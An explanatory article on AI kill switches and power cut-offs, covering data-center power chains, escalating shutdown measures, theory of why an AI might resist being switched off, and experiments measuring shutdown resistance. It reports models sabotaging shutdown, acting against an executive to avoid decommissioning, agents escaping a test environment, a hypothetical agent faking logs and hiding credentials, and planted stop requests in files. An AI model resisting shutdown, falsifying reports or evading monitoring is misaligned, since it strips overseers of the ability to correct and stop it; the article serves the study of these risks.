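# Fail-safe shutdown of AI systems: power cut-offs and other external switches, and whether they can be kept out of an AI's reach

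## What is a fail-safe shutdown for AI, and at which points could one act?

A fail-safe shutdown stops an artificial intelligence (AI) system from outside, even when part of the stopping equipment breaks. If a signal is lost or a power supply fails, the machines halt. Most public discussion uses the looser term "kill switch", which covers any means of stopping an AI system quickly in an emergency, fail-safe or not. The most familiar proposal is the power cut-off, which cuts electricity to the machines an AI runs on. Other proposed switches would act on the network connection, the chips, or the accounts and passwords the system uses to reach the rest of the world.

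The danger behind these proposals is loss of control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, uses a definition from the research organization RAND, under which loss of control occurs when "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The paper distinguishes this from misuse by a person and from ordinary breakdown, because in both of those cases the authorities can order an owner to act. Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that an AI kill switch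 was still "more of an aspiration than a reality".

### What "fail-safe" means

In engineering, "fail-safe" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) defines a system as fail-safe with respect to a given failure if that failure "leads directly to a safe condition". A system that becomes safe only after a backup starts up does not qualify. The agency adds that the term is meaningful only when the failure is specified, since the same system can be fail-safe against one fault but not another.

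Train brakes show that a fail-safe design can cover some faults and miss others. A pipe full of compressed air runs the length of a freight train. To brake, the engineer lets air out of the pipe, and valves on each car respond to the falling pressure by applying the brakes. A burst hose also lets air out, so it stops the train too. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Two-Way End-of-Train Telemetry Devices* (1997), a US safety rule, calls the brakes "failsafe" for this reason. The agency wrote the rule because the design does not cover a blocked pipe. The fall in pressure never reaches the cars behind the blockage, so they do not brake. In February 1996 a freight train derailed on a steep descent at Cajon Pass in California, killing two of its crew. The agency, with the investigation still open, thought that a means of braking from the rear could have prevented it. Its rule required many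 freight trains to carry a radio unit at the back that can start an emergency stop from that end. Unlike the pipe, the radio unit does not stop the train when its link fails, because it has to receive a message before it acts.

Nuclear reactors use electricity for the same purpose as the compressed air. *Control Element Drive Mechanisms* (2008), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, covers a type of reactor in which electromagnets hold up the control rods. Opening a set of circuit breakers cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods drop under their own weight into the core, where they absorb neutrons and end the chain reaction. Each breaker has two coils that can open it. One acts when it loses current and the other when it receives current, so only the first is fail-safe against a cut wire. A flywheel in the power supply keeps the magnets energized through an interruption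 of about a second, so that a flicker does not shut down the reactor. Data centers go much further, with batteries and generators that can keep the machines running after the grid supply is lost.

Control rods designed to fall into a reactor core when power is lost can still stick on the way down. In a 1996 bulletin, the NRC warned reactor operators of recent events in which rods had not gone fully into the core after a shutdown signal. A design that turns a loss of power into a shutdown gives no protection against this fault. The IAEA also notes that even devices needing no outside power or signal remain open to "willful human interference". Unlike the designer of a brake, the designer of an AI shutdown also has to plan for interference by the system the device is meant to stop.

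An emergency stop button is different because, however well made, it does nothing until somebody presses it. The law professor Oren Perez, in *The Law of Stop* (2026), describes a case in a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past and nobody pressed the marked red button beside him. He died ten days later. The hazard was obvious and anyone could have pressed the button without permission or expertise, but the stop came too late. Perez points out that the opposite error is also possible, because an escalator that stops without cause can throw people off their feet.

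A dead man's switch stops a system unless someone keeps renewing permission for it to run. A train driver, for example, keeps a pedal or handle pressed, and the train brakes if the driver collapses and lets go. Nitzberg described to Hall a version for AI in which every data-center chip would need a message from the authorities each minute and would stop working without it. Such a switch handles cases where the operators are dead, absent or cut off, but it helps much less when they are mistaken, because people who see nothing wrong will go on renewing the permission.

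### What there is to switch off

The core of an AI system is a trained model, which is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, so the system isn't tied to a single machine that could be unplugged. To answer a question, a computer loads the weights into the memory of specialized chips, turns the question into numbers, and combines the two in a very long series of multiplications and additions. In a language model, the result is a fragment of text, often a single word or part of one. The computer adds the fragment to the text so far and repeats the calculation to produce the next one. Large models need many chips working together, so they usually run in data centers, buildings that supply thousands of machines with electricity, cooling and network connections.

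So far this produces only text. A separate, fairly ordinary program turns the text into action. When the model's output requests a step, such as running some code or sending a message, the program carries it out and feeds the result back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats. A model connected in this way to tools and accounts, and using them to act over many steps, is an agent. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, adds that an agent makes plans and acts "with little to no human oversight". It also distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or a content filter.

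The parts of an agent may sit in different places and belong to different firms. Perez counts among them the language model, its tools, its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open accounts), the cloud infrastructure and the human users, and warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. For example, the model might run on a cloud company's chips, while the program that acts on its output runs on a customer's machine and holds credentials for accounts at several other companies. Cutting power to the chips leaves the customer's program with no output to act on, unless it can call a different model. If only the customer's program is shut down, the model keeps running for other customers.

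Where a shutdown could act also depends on whether the machines are training a model or serving it. Training is the long computation that sets the model's weights, and serving is running the finished model. Colgan and colleagues observe that serving takes far less computing power than training, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it. A shutdown plan that covers only the large training facilities would therefore miss many of the places where a finished model could run.

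Shutting down an AI system does not delete it. When the power is cut, the chips lose the contents of their working memory, including the calculation under way, but the model's weights remain on storage drives, as a document remains on a laptop whose battery has run out. The owner can therefore restart the model after a mistaken shutdown, but so can anyone else who has a copy of the weights. Copies running in other buildings are unaffected. A shutdown also does not undo what an agent has already done, such as sending messages or opening accounts, which stay open until someone finds and closes them.

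### Six rungs, from monitoring to the grid

Having so many parts creates many places to intervene. Colgan and colleagues arrange these as a series of escalating responses and ask, for each one, who would have to act and what could go wrong. The series covers facilities in the United States and the powers of US authorities.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or no human watches carefully enough |
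| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order could help but takes time |
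| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties must act, one missed path is enough to defeat them, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

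The deployer is the firm that puts a model to use, which may not be the firm that developed it. Transit providers carry traffic between networks, internet exchanges are places where networks connect, and colocation operators rent data-center space to other companies.

Grid disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response. It matters only if the earlier ones have failed, which Colgan and colleagues think could happen in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act. Its own monitoring and credentials may be used against it. Or the people in charge may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could bring about all four together by deceiving or coercing the people who would give the order, and Colgan and colleagues describe this combination as the situation an adversarial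 system would try to arrange. They also see early signs that the first two responses could fail, since agents under test may be able to get round monitoring, and agents have acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

The white paper uses a hypothetical case to show where a power cut-off might be wanted. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased machines in a colocation data center. The license gives the original developer no operational control over the adapted agent, so the developer cannot stop it. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. It begins to extract payments that it labels consulting fees. Throughout, it gives the firm false logs, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing. Nobody has a full list of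 the agent's accounts, but it runs in a building with a physical address, where its power could be cut.

The case for cutting power depends on the danger being moderate, with a moderately capable system running on hardware that the authorities can identify. In a civilizational emergency, according to the white paper, officials might ignore legal obstacles anyway. Cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up on other computers faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order.

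The steps on the ladder get blunter only roughly in order, because an intervention's level doesn't determine its breadth. In *AI Kill Switches* (November 2026), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorted interventions by level, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI. Every level includes both narrow and broad actions. On the network, an intervention owner can block a single address or sever the connections among many. In the data center, an intervention owner can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

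A data center's own staff can cut power quite precisely, but a utility cannot pick out one customer's chips inside a shared building. Precision matters because a broader action disrupts more bystanders. Feldgoise and colleagues would fit the action to the incident. If a malicious person is misusing a commercial model, blocking that person's internet address or access may be enough. If an agent has escaped its test environment without its deployer's knowledge, stopping it may require several broader switches at once and coordination among their owners. Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident originates, which is the least disruptive action that would halt it, who owns the relevant switch and how to reach them, and how to check afterwards that the action worked.

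Those things are hard to know during an incident. Perez recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the open internet, and some 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face, the victim, was on none of the six rungs. It could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not switch them off.

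### Why a switch outside the software

The last rungs are blunt and legally awkward, but they work even if the software does not respond to commands. A command to stop works only if the program receives it and carries it out, and a bug or an agent with enough access might interfere with that. A chip without electricity computes nothing, however capable the model is. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, and that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. He called doing the same on a global scale almost impossible.

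Other experts object to the image of a single switch. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School described to Hall an "ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and argued that these depend on companies deciding in advance how to respond. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute thought it was reductive to boil so many interconnected technologies down to one switch. Perez, writing as a lawyer, similarly describes a means of interruption as an institutional practice, in which somebody must have the authority to act and evidence to act on. The six rungs support these critics, since no single actor in the table can stop every kind of system. But an organization with good policies still needs some way to stop a machine that does not respond to commands, and cutting its power is the simplest one available.

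The idea of controlling a thinking machine by cutting its power is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned it briefly in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951. Near the end, while discussing why people dislike the idea of thinking machines, he says that machines more intelligent than people would humble the whole species, "even if we could" keep control of them by "turning off the power at strategic moments". His subject is human pride, and he leaves open whether cutting the power would work.

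Nine years later, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, took up the practical difficulty in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that being able to change a machine's course is not enough to prevent a disaster, because we may lack the information that would tell us to do so. He compared this to ataxia, in which patients have sound muscles but cannot stand because they don't sense where their limbs are. When a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". A power cut-off lets people stop a machine but doesn't tell them when to use it. The firm in the Brown example could cut off its agent at any time but has no reason to, because the logs look normal.

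Neither text describes a machine that acts to keep its own power on. Turing describes clever machines, and Wiener describes fast ones that cause trouble mostly because people are slower. Wiener comes closest to describing a machine that resists control in a passage on slavery. He writes that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and he supposes that many clever Greek slaves in Rome ended up directing their masters.

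## Would an AI system try to avoid being switched off?

In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine with no fear of death could still resist being switched off, simply because it has a goal that it cannot reach once it has stopped. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known form, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the passage in which Russell explains it. If a machine sent to fetch coffee is intelligent enough, it will work out that it fails if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch becomes one of the steps in getting the coffee. The same holds for curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. Russell expects AI systems to act in advance to preserve themselves, given "more or less any definite objective".

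Words like "goal" and "prefer" are shorthand here. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses them for a system that acts as if it had goals, just as a chess program acts as if it wanted checkmate. Shutdown resistance is behavior by which an AI system prevents, delays or evades being switched off, regardless of what is going on inside the system.

### What the argument assumes

The argument does not apply to every program. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind. It has no information about the people who could shut it down and no means of stopping them, so whether it stops depends only on what they want. A system can resist shutdown when its model of the world includes its own off switch and it has some way to interfere with that switch. Developers are moving toward both conditions by building agents that understand the wider world and connecting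 them to tools.

It is harder to tell whether a system has the "definite objective" that Russell's argument requires. Nobody writes a single objective into a language model. As Conitzer notes, a goal given in a prompt is not the only influence on the output, and earlier training or higher-level instructions may conflict with it. If a system's aims change from one conversation to the next, it has no lasting goal that its survival would serve, and the argument gives no reason to expect it to protect itself in the long run. The argument may still apply during a task, because finishing the task is a definite objective, even if a short-lived one.

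Even a system with stable goals might not resist being switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying on may help with one goal and still be the wrong choice when the system weighs all its goals. An assistant that aims both to fetch coffee and to respect its owner's wishes has a reason to stop when the owner asks. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would thwart many goals, so systems would not necessarily resist shutdown when staying on would lead to one. This second point matters less for a power cut-off. Thorstad is responding to fears of human extinction or something comparable, whereas the hacking agent in the Brown white paper's hypothetical case does much less harm, and that harm interferes with none of its goals.

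Some researchers have tried to derive shutdown resistance from the way systems learn. Thorstad examines a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that training constrains a system only in the situations it has met, and that every set of rewards that fits the training is equally likely to be the one the system has learned. Their result concerns a system in an unfamiliar situation, where it can either shut down or move on to states that it can keep returning to. If the system gives enough weight to the future, it is unlikely to shut down, because for every set of rewards that favors shutting down, there are others that favor carrying on. Each of these can be constructed by swapping the value of being off with the value of one of the states the system can keep returning to.

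Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because current models apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what most possible goals would lead an agent to do is a poor guide to what a particular agent will do.

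### The off-switch game

A machine built to serve someone's interests may have a good reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the choice as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it does not know whether the action it is considering would do so. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off.

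Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a human who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Deferring is the robot's best option because the human allows a good action and stops a bad one, which turns a possible loss of 10 into 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that the robot does best to leave the switch working as long as the human chooses rationally and the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

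But people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*. Acting without deferring is worth 2, so deferring is better only if *e* is below 0.4. If the human decides by tossing a coin, *e* is 0.5 and deferring is worth only 1, so the robot does better to go ahead.

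With these payoffs, the threshold equals the robot's chance of being wrong about the action whenever it leans toward acting, which is why it is 0.4 here. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it defers only to a human who errs less than 5% of the time. Sometimes people would want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger an off switch. Their own model of human error is less crude than a fixed rate, since it makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, later solved the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

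In an emergency, the conditions for deferring may be hard to meet. Wiener worried that people may not know in time what a fast machine is doing, which in this game means a high *e*. A system that knows more may also be more confident, and then it will tolerate fewer human errors. Conitzer adds that people have to judge correctly and then act on that judgment, and that they may be tempted to leave a suspect system running because it is useful.

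Attaching a very large penalty to disobeying a stop command may not be enough to avoid these calculations. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a human. As Perez summarizes the result, no finite penalty makes disobedience always impermissible, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The designer has to rank the stop command strictly above every other objective.

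### Thornley's theorems

Thornley considers designers who want an agent that is both useful and easy to stop. Such an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In the basic setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press.

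The theorem for this setting rests on assumptions that look mild. In Thorstad's restatement there are six:

- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It favors a higher chance of the outcome it prefers.
- Shifting probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.
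- It does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Thornley's first theorem follows from these assumptions. Suppose the shutdown button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent does nothing and a 10% chance if it interferes. An agent that even slightly prefers staying on gets its preferred outcome 90% of the time by interfering and 50% of the time otherwise, so it reliably interferes. An agent that prefers to be off reliably tries to get the button pressed.

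An agent with no preference about the state of the button would be safe, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have one. To be useful, an agent has to distinguish better outcomes from worse ones, and if it does so finely enough, it will prefer one state of the button in many situations. According to the third theorem, an agent patient enough to be useful will give something up now to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

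Thornley's theorems apply only to agents that meet certain conditions, so Thornley does not conclude that every AI will resist being switched off. To be sure that an agent will not interfere with the shutdown button, its designers must know that it violates at least one of those conditions. Thornley therefore looks for a condition that developers could train an agent to violate without making it useless or unsafe, and reports that a cursory search found no clear candidate.

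Thorstad's main objection is that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what is in its mouth than not, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down likewise changes the situation. It is evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and an agent that gives weight to human wishes will not rank ignoring the request equally with honoring it. Thorstad argues that the theorem leads to a catastrophe only if one also assumes that the agent is badly mistaken about what people want or largely indifferent to it. This seems right as a criticism of what the theorems can prove, but it is less reassuring to someone designing an emergency switch, which has to work on agents whose training has failed in just this way.

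Some researchers are trying to train agents that have no preference between futures of different lengths. Thorstad describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues in small simulated grids, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to prolong the game. The trained agents chose short and long games about equally often, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in games of either length. But they made no special effort to prolong the game, even though a longer game can contain far more coins. Thorstad calls this kind of performance loss a "safety tax" and doubts that it is worth accepting until there is better evidence that shutdown resistance is a serious danger.

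### Learners that get interrupted

A system might also learn from experience to avoid its switch, without reasoning about it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. The robot now averages only 0.5 for the outdoor job, so the shutdowns have unintentionally given it a reason to stay inside, even though the reward for each job was correct.

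Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behavior, not as part of its task. They call a learner safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it comes to behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some standard learning methods already have this property. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the robot will take the best available action next. An override changes what the robot does next but not that estimate, so the robot doesn't learn to avoid overrides, provided that they leave it enough opportunity to explore. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, so overrides affect what it learns, but a simple change fixes this. Leike and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, note that policy-gradient methods, another common family, also lack the property unless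 modified.

Orseau and Armstrong extend the proof to an idealized learner far more capable than anything one could build, as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would have to resist being switched off. But the guarantee covers only overrides that designers have built into the agent. A power cut comes from outside, and a system that learns about power cuts the way it learns about any other event could still learn to avoid them.

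### An AI whose goal is shutdown

In March 2026 Conitzer proposed that, if a capable AI will protect whatever serves its goal, its designers could make shutdown the goal. The AI's primary objective would be to shut itself down, and its secondary objective would be the work people want from it. A system too weak to reach the shutdown button would do the work, while one capable enough to alarm its makers would be able to reach the button and would press it. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high, and credits earlier versions of the idea to Jarryd Martin and colleagues and to Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson.

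The design uses two sandboxes, or closed computing environments, one inside the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can escape it and reach the shutdown button just outside. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. If they are worried about the AI gaining free access to the internet, they could set up a public web page that triggers the shutdown as soon as the AI visits it.

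Conitzer raises most of the objections in the same paper. The AI might reach its goal destructively, in the extreme case by blowing up the world, or it might first create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. If its earlier training taught it to complete every objective, it might postpone the shutdown until it had finished the secondary task. People might come to depend on a system that one day reaches the button and shuts itself off. They might also respond to each shutdown by restarting the system behind a stronger inner wall, until it could no longer shut itself off when it should. Thornley also holds that an agent that tries to cause its own shutdown has failed one of the requirements.

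Conitzer sketches a proof that the scheme would keep anyone from ever creating a dangerous AI, mainly to show how many assumptions the proof needs. Designers must foresee every dangerous ability and make the button reachable at a lower level of ability. Progress must be gradual enough that developers test a system able to reach the button before they build a dangerous one. The tested system must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems. Perez observes that no engineer can guarantee that last condition. Conitzer more modestly suggests adding the shutdown goal to other safety methods, where it might help even if the designers have overlooked some dangers. It would still work only if the AI had acquired the goal they meant to give it.

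### What experiments have found

In experiments, how often AI models resist shutdown ranges from almost never to almost always, and much of the difference comes from the setting. Rates are highest when the shutdown conflicts with something the model is trying to do. Perez describes work by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models in which a shutdown would cut short an assigned task. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow it. In an Anthropic study, Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed leading models in a simulated company and threatened them with decommissioning. The five models whose figures Perez lists took harmful action against the executive responsible at rates of 79% to 96%.

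In the Schlatter results, how often models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. According to Thorstad, a request to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Perez reports that most models were more likely to resist when the same request appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's message. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions about how to shut down eliminated the resistance in the three leading models they tested. The resistance also disappeared when the models were told that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. Unclear instructions and an unfinished task therefore seem a better explanation than a drive to survive. Resistance caused by confusion can still prevent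 an operator from stopping the model.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tested 21 agents in realistic scenarios in which nobody asks for anything harmful. The agents took risky actions in 15.8% of cases where avoiding shutdown was the possible motive, compared with 26.0% where the possible motive was saving effort and an average of 20.9% across all motives. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rate for shutdown is relatively low because safety training has concentrated on it. The 15.8% figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because it includes risky actions of any kind, such as disclosing private data.

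All of these studies include models that developers have since replaced. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2026. The researchers inserted a request to stop into records of 150 software tasks or sessions, using six wordings and ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Overall, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

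Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, so the request arrived as plain text with no proof of who had sent it. In a third set, they planted a stop request in a file or query result that the model read while working. The correct response was to ignore it. The table gives the results for command-line tasks, on which compliance was worst.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
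|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that ignores an unsigned request may be doing the right thing, since anyone could have written it. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely failed to stop for a genuine request, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones. Perez cites a deployed agent that shut itself down and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. Stop signals placed in the web pages that an agent reads are also unreliable. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested them on agents carrying out harmful tasks in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, and the results varied greatly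 by model.

In the tests that Biyani and colleagues built from real developers' sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid, so doubt about the sender does not explain every failure. Across all the tests, many of the reasons models gave concerned unfinished work. In most failures on the two sets of benchmark tasks, the model kept issuing commands for its task without openly refusing, so an operator who watched only for refusals would miss these failures.

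These low rates measure only whether a model obeys a request it has already received. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would score as fully compliant. The models' goals in these tests also came from their assigned tasks, so the results don't show how a model would behave if training had given it a harmful goal of its own. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

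There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment, which Perez takes as a sign that such behavior is no longer confined to experiments. But investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test was scoring them. The incident was a failure of containment, and it is weak evidence of how the same agents would have responded to a shutdown.

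### What this means for the switch

A signed stop request is a sensible first step. It is quick, it affects only the agent that receives it, and the best models of 2026 nearly always obey it. The remaining failures matter more as the number of agents grows. If 1,200 agents, the number that broke out in July, received such a request, a failure rate of 0.3% would leave three or four running, and 11.7% would leave about 140. Those figures assume that agents would behave in a real emergency as they did in the tests, which may be optimistic.

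For this reason Perez argues that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass. Whoever controls the program that acts on the model's output can revoke its credentials or cut its connection, whatever the model produces. Cutting the power stops the output. Neither measure depends on the model following an instruction to stop, provided the agent has no access to the equipment that carries it out.

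## What happens when a data center's electricity is cut?

Cutting the power stops a model only if electricity no longer reaches its chips, and data centers have backup systems to keep it flowing. When the grid supply fails, batteries take over immediately, followed by generators. Depending on where someone cuts the power, the chips may stop within a fraction of a second or keep running for days.

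### From the transmission line to the chip

A large data center draws power from high-voltage transmission lines, such as the 230,000-volt lines in northern Virginia. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage. The utility can cut the power there by opening circuit breakers from its control room, and the regional grid operator, which balances supply and demand, can instruct the utility to do so.

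Current flows from the substation to the site's switchgear, rows of large breakers that divide it among the building's halls. The data center's operator controls these breakers. The generators usually connect here too, so if someone opens the breaker on the incoming line, the controls detect the loss of voltage and start the generators, just as they would in a blackout.

Generators take some seconds to start, and computers cannot run that long without power, so an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) covers the gap. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes the main designs in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). In a centralized design, each UPS serves 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment and switches it to a bank of batteries when the grid voltage dips. The batteries have to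 last only through a short disturbance, or until a generator is running. Other data centers put small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks that hold the servers. A rotary UPS uses a heavy flywheel, whose momentum keeps the power flowing while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

Cables run from the UPS to the racks, usually along two separate routes so that the servers keep running if one fails. Each server's power supply stores enough charge to keep it running for 10 or 20 milliseconds. When that charge runs out, the chips stop mid-calculation.

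| Where the circuit opens | Who can open it | What the chips run on next | How long they keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line or utility substation | Utility, sometimes on the grid operator's instruction | Batteries, then generators | Until the fuel runs out |
| Incoming breaker in the site's switchgear | Data center operator | Batteries, then generators | Until the fuel runs out |
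| Incoming breaker, with the generators also disabled | Data center operator | Batteries | Minutes |
| Output of a central UPS | Data center operator, or a person at an emergency button | Charge stored in each server | A fraction of a second |
| Both supplies to one rack | Data center operator or its tenant | Charge stored in each server, or batteries in the rack | A fraction of a second, or minutes with rack batteries |

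Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, usually near the exit, for fires and electric shocks. It disconnects the equipment from both the grid and the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), including its batteries, because the UPS would otherwise keep the room's cables live and endanger firefighters. The button also has to disconnect any batteries in the racks, and it usually shuts off the room's cooling. No backup power takes over afterwards. Of the switches in ordinary use, this one comes closest to what a power cut-off for AI would need to do, but it covers a single room and somebody has to be there to press it. Many operators leave it out where the electrical code allows, because pressing it by mistake cuts power to every customer's equipment in the room.

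Whether such a button is fail-safe depends on its wiring, as with the reactor breakers described earlier. If the breaker opens when it loses current, a cut wire shuts off the room's power. An operator who sells uninterrupted service has a reason to prefer a breaker that opens when it receives current, but with that design a cut wire leaves the button unable to shut off the power.

### A 100-megawatt site on its own power

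Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 80,000 American homes. To run on batteries for five minutes, it needs 100 × 5/60, or about 8.3 megawatt-hours of storage. Running on generators for 48 hours takes 4,800 megawatt-hours, or about 1.3 million liters of diesel at 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the generators convert about 37% of the fuel's energy (about 10 kilowatt-hours per liter) into electricity, which is normal for a large diesel engine.

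Five minutes and 48 hours are round figures, and real sites vary a good deal. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires them to store only 12 hours of fuel. At full load, this site would burn 27,000 liters an hour, nearly a full road tanker, so 12 hours of fuel would be about 324,000 liters. Some operators store enough for several days, and many have contracts for emergency deliveries. Authorities trying to exhaust the site's fuel would have to stop the tankers as well as the grid supply.

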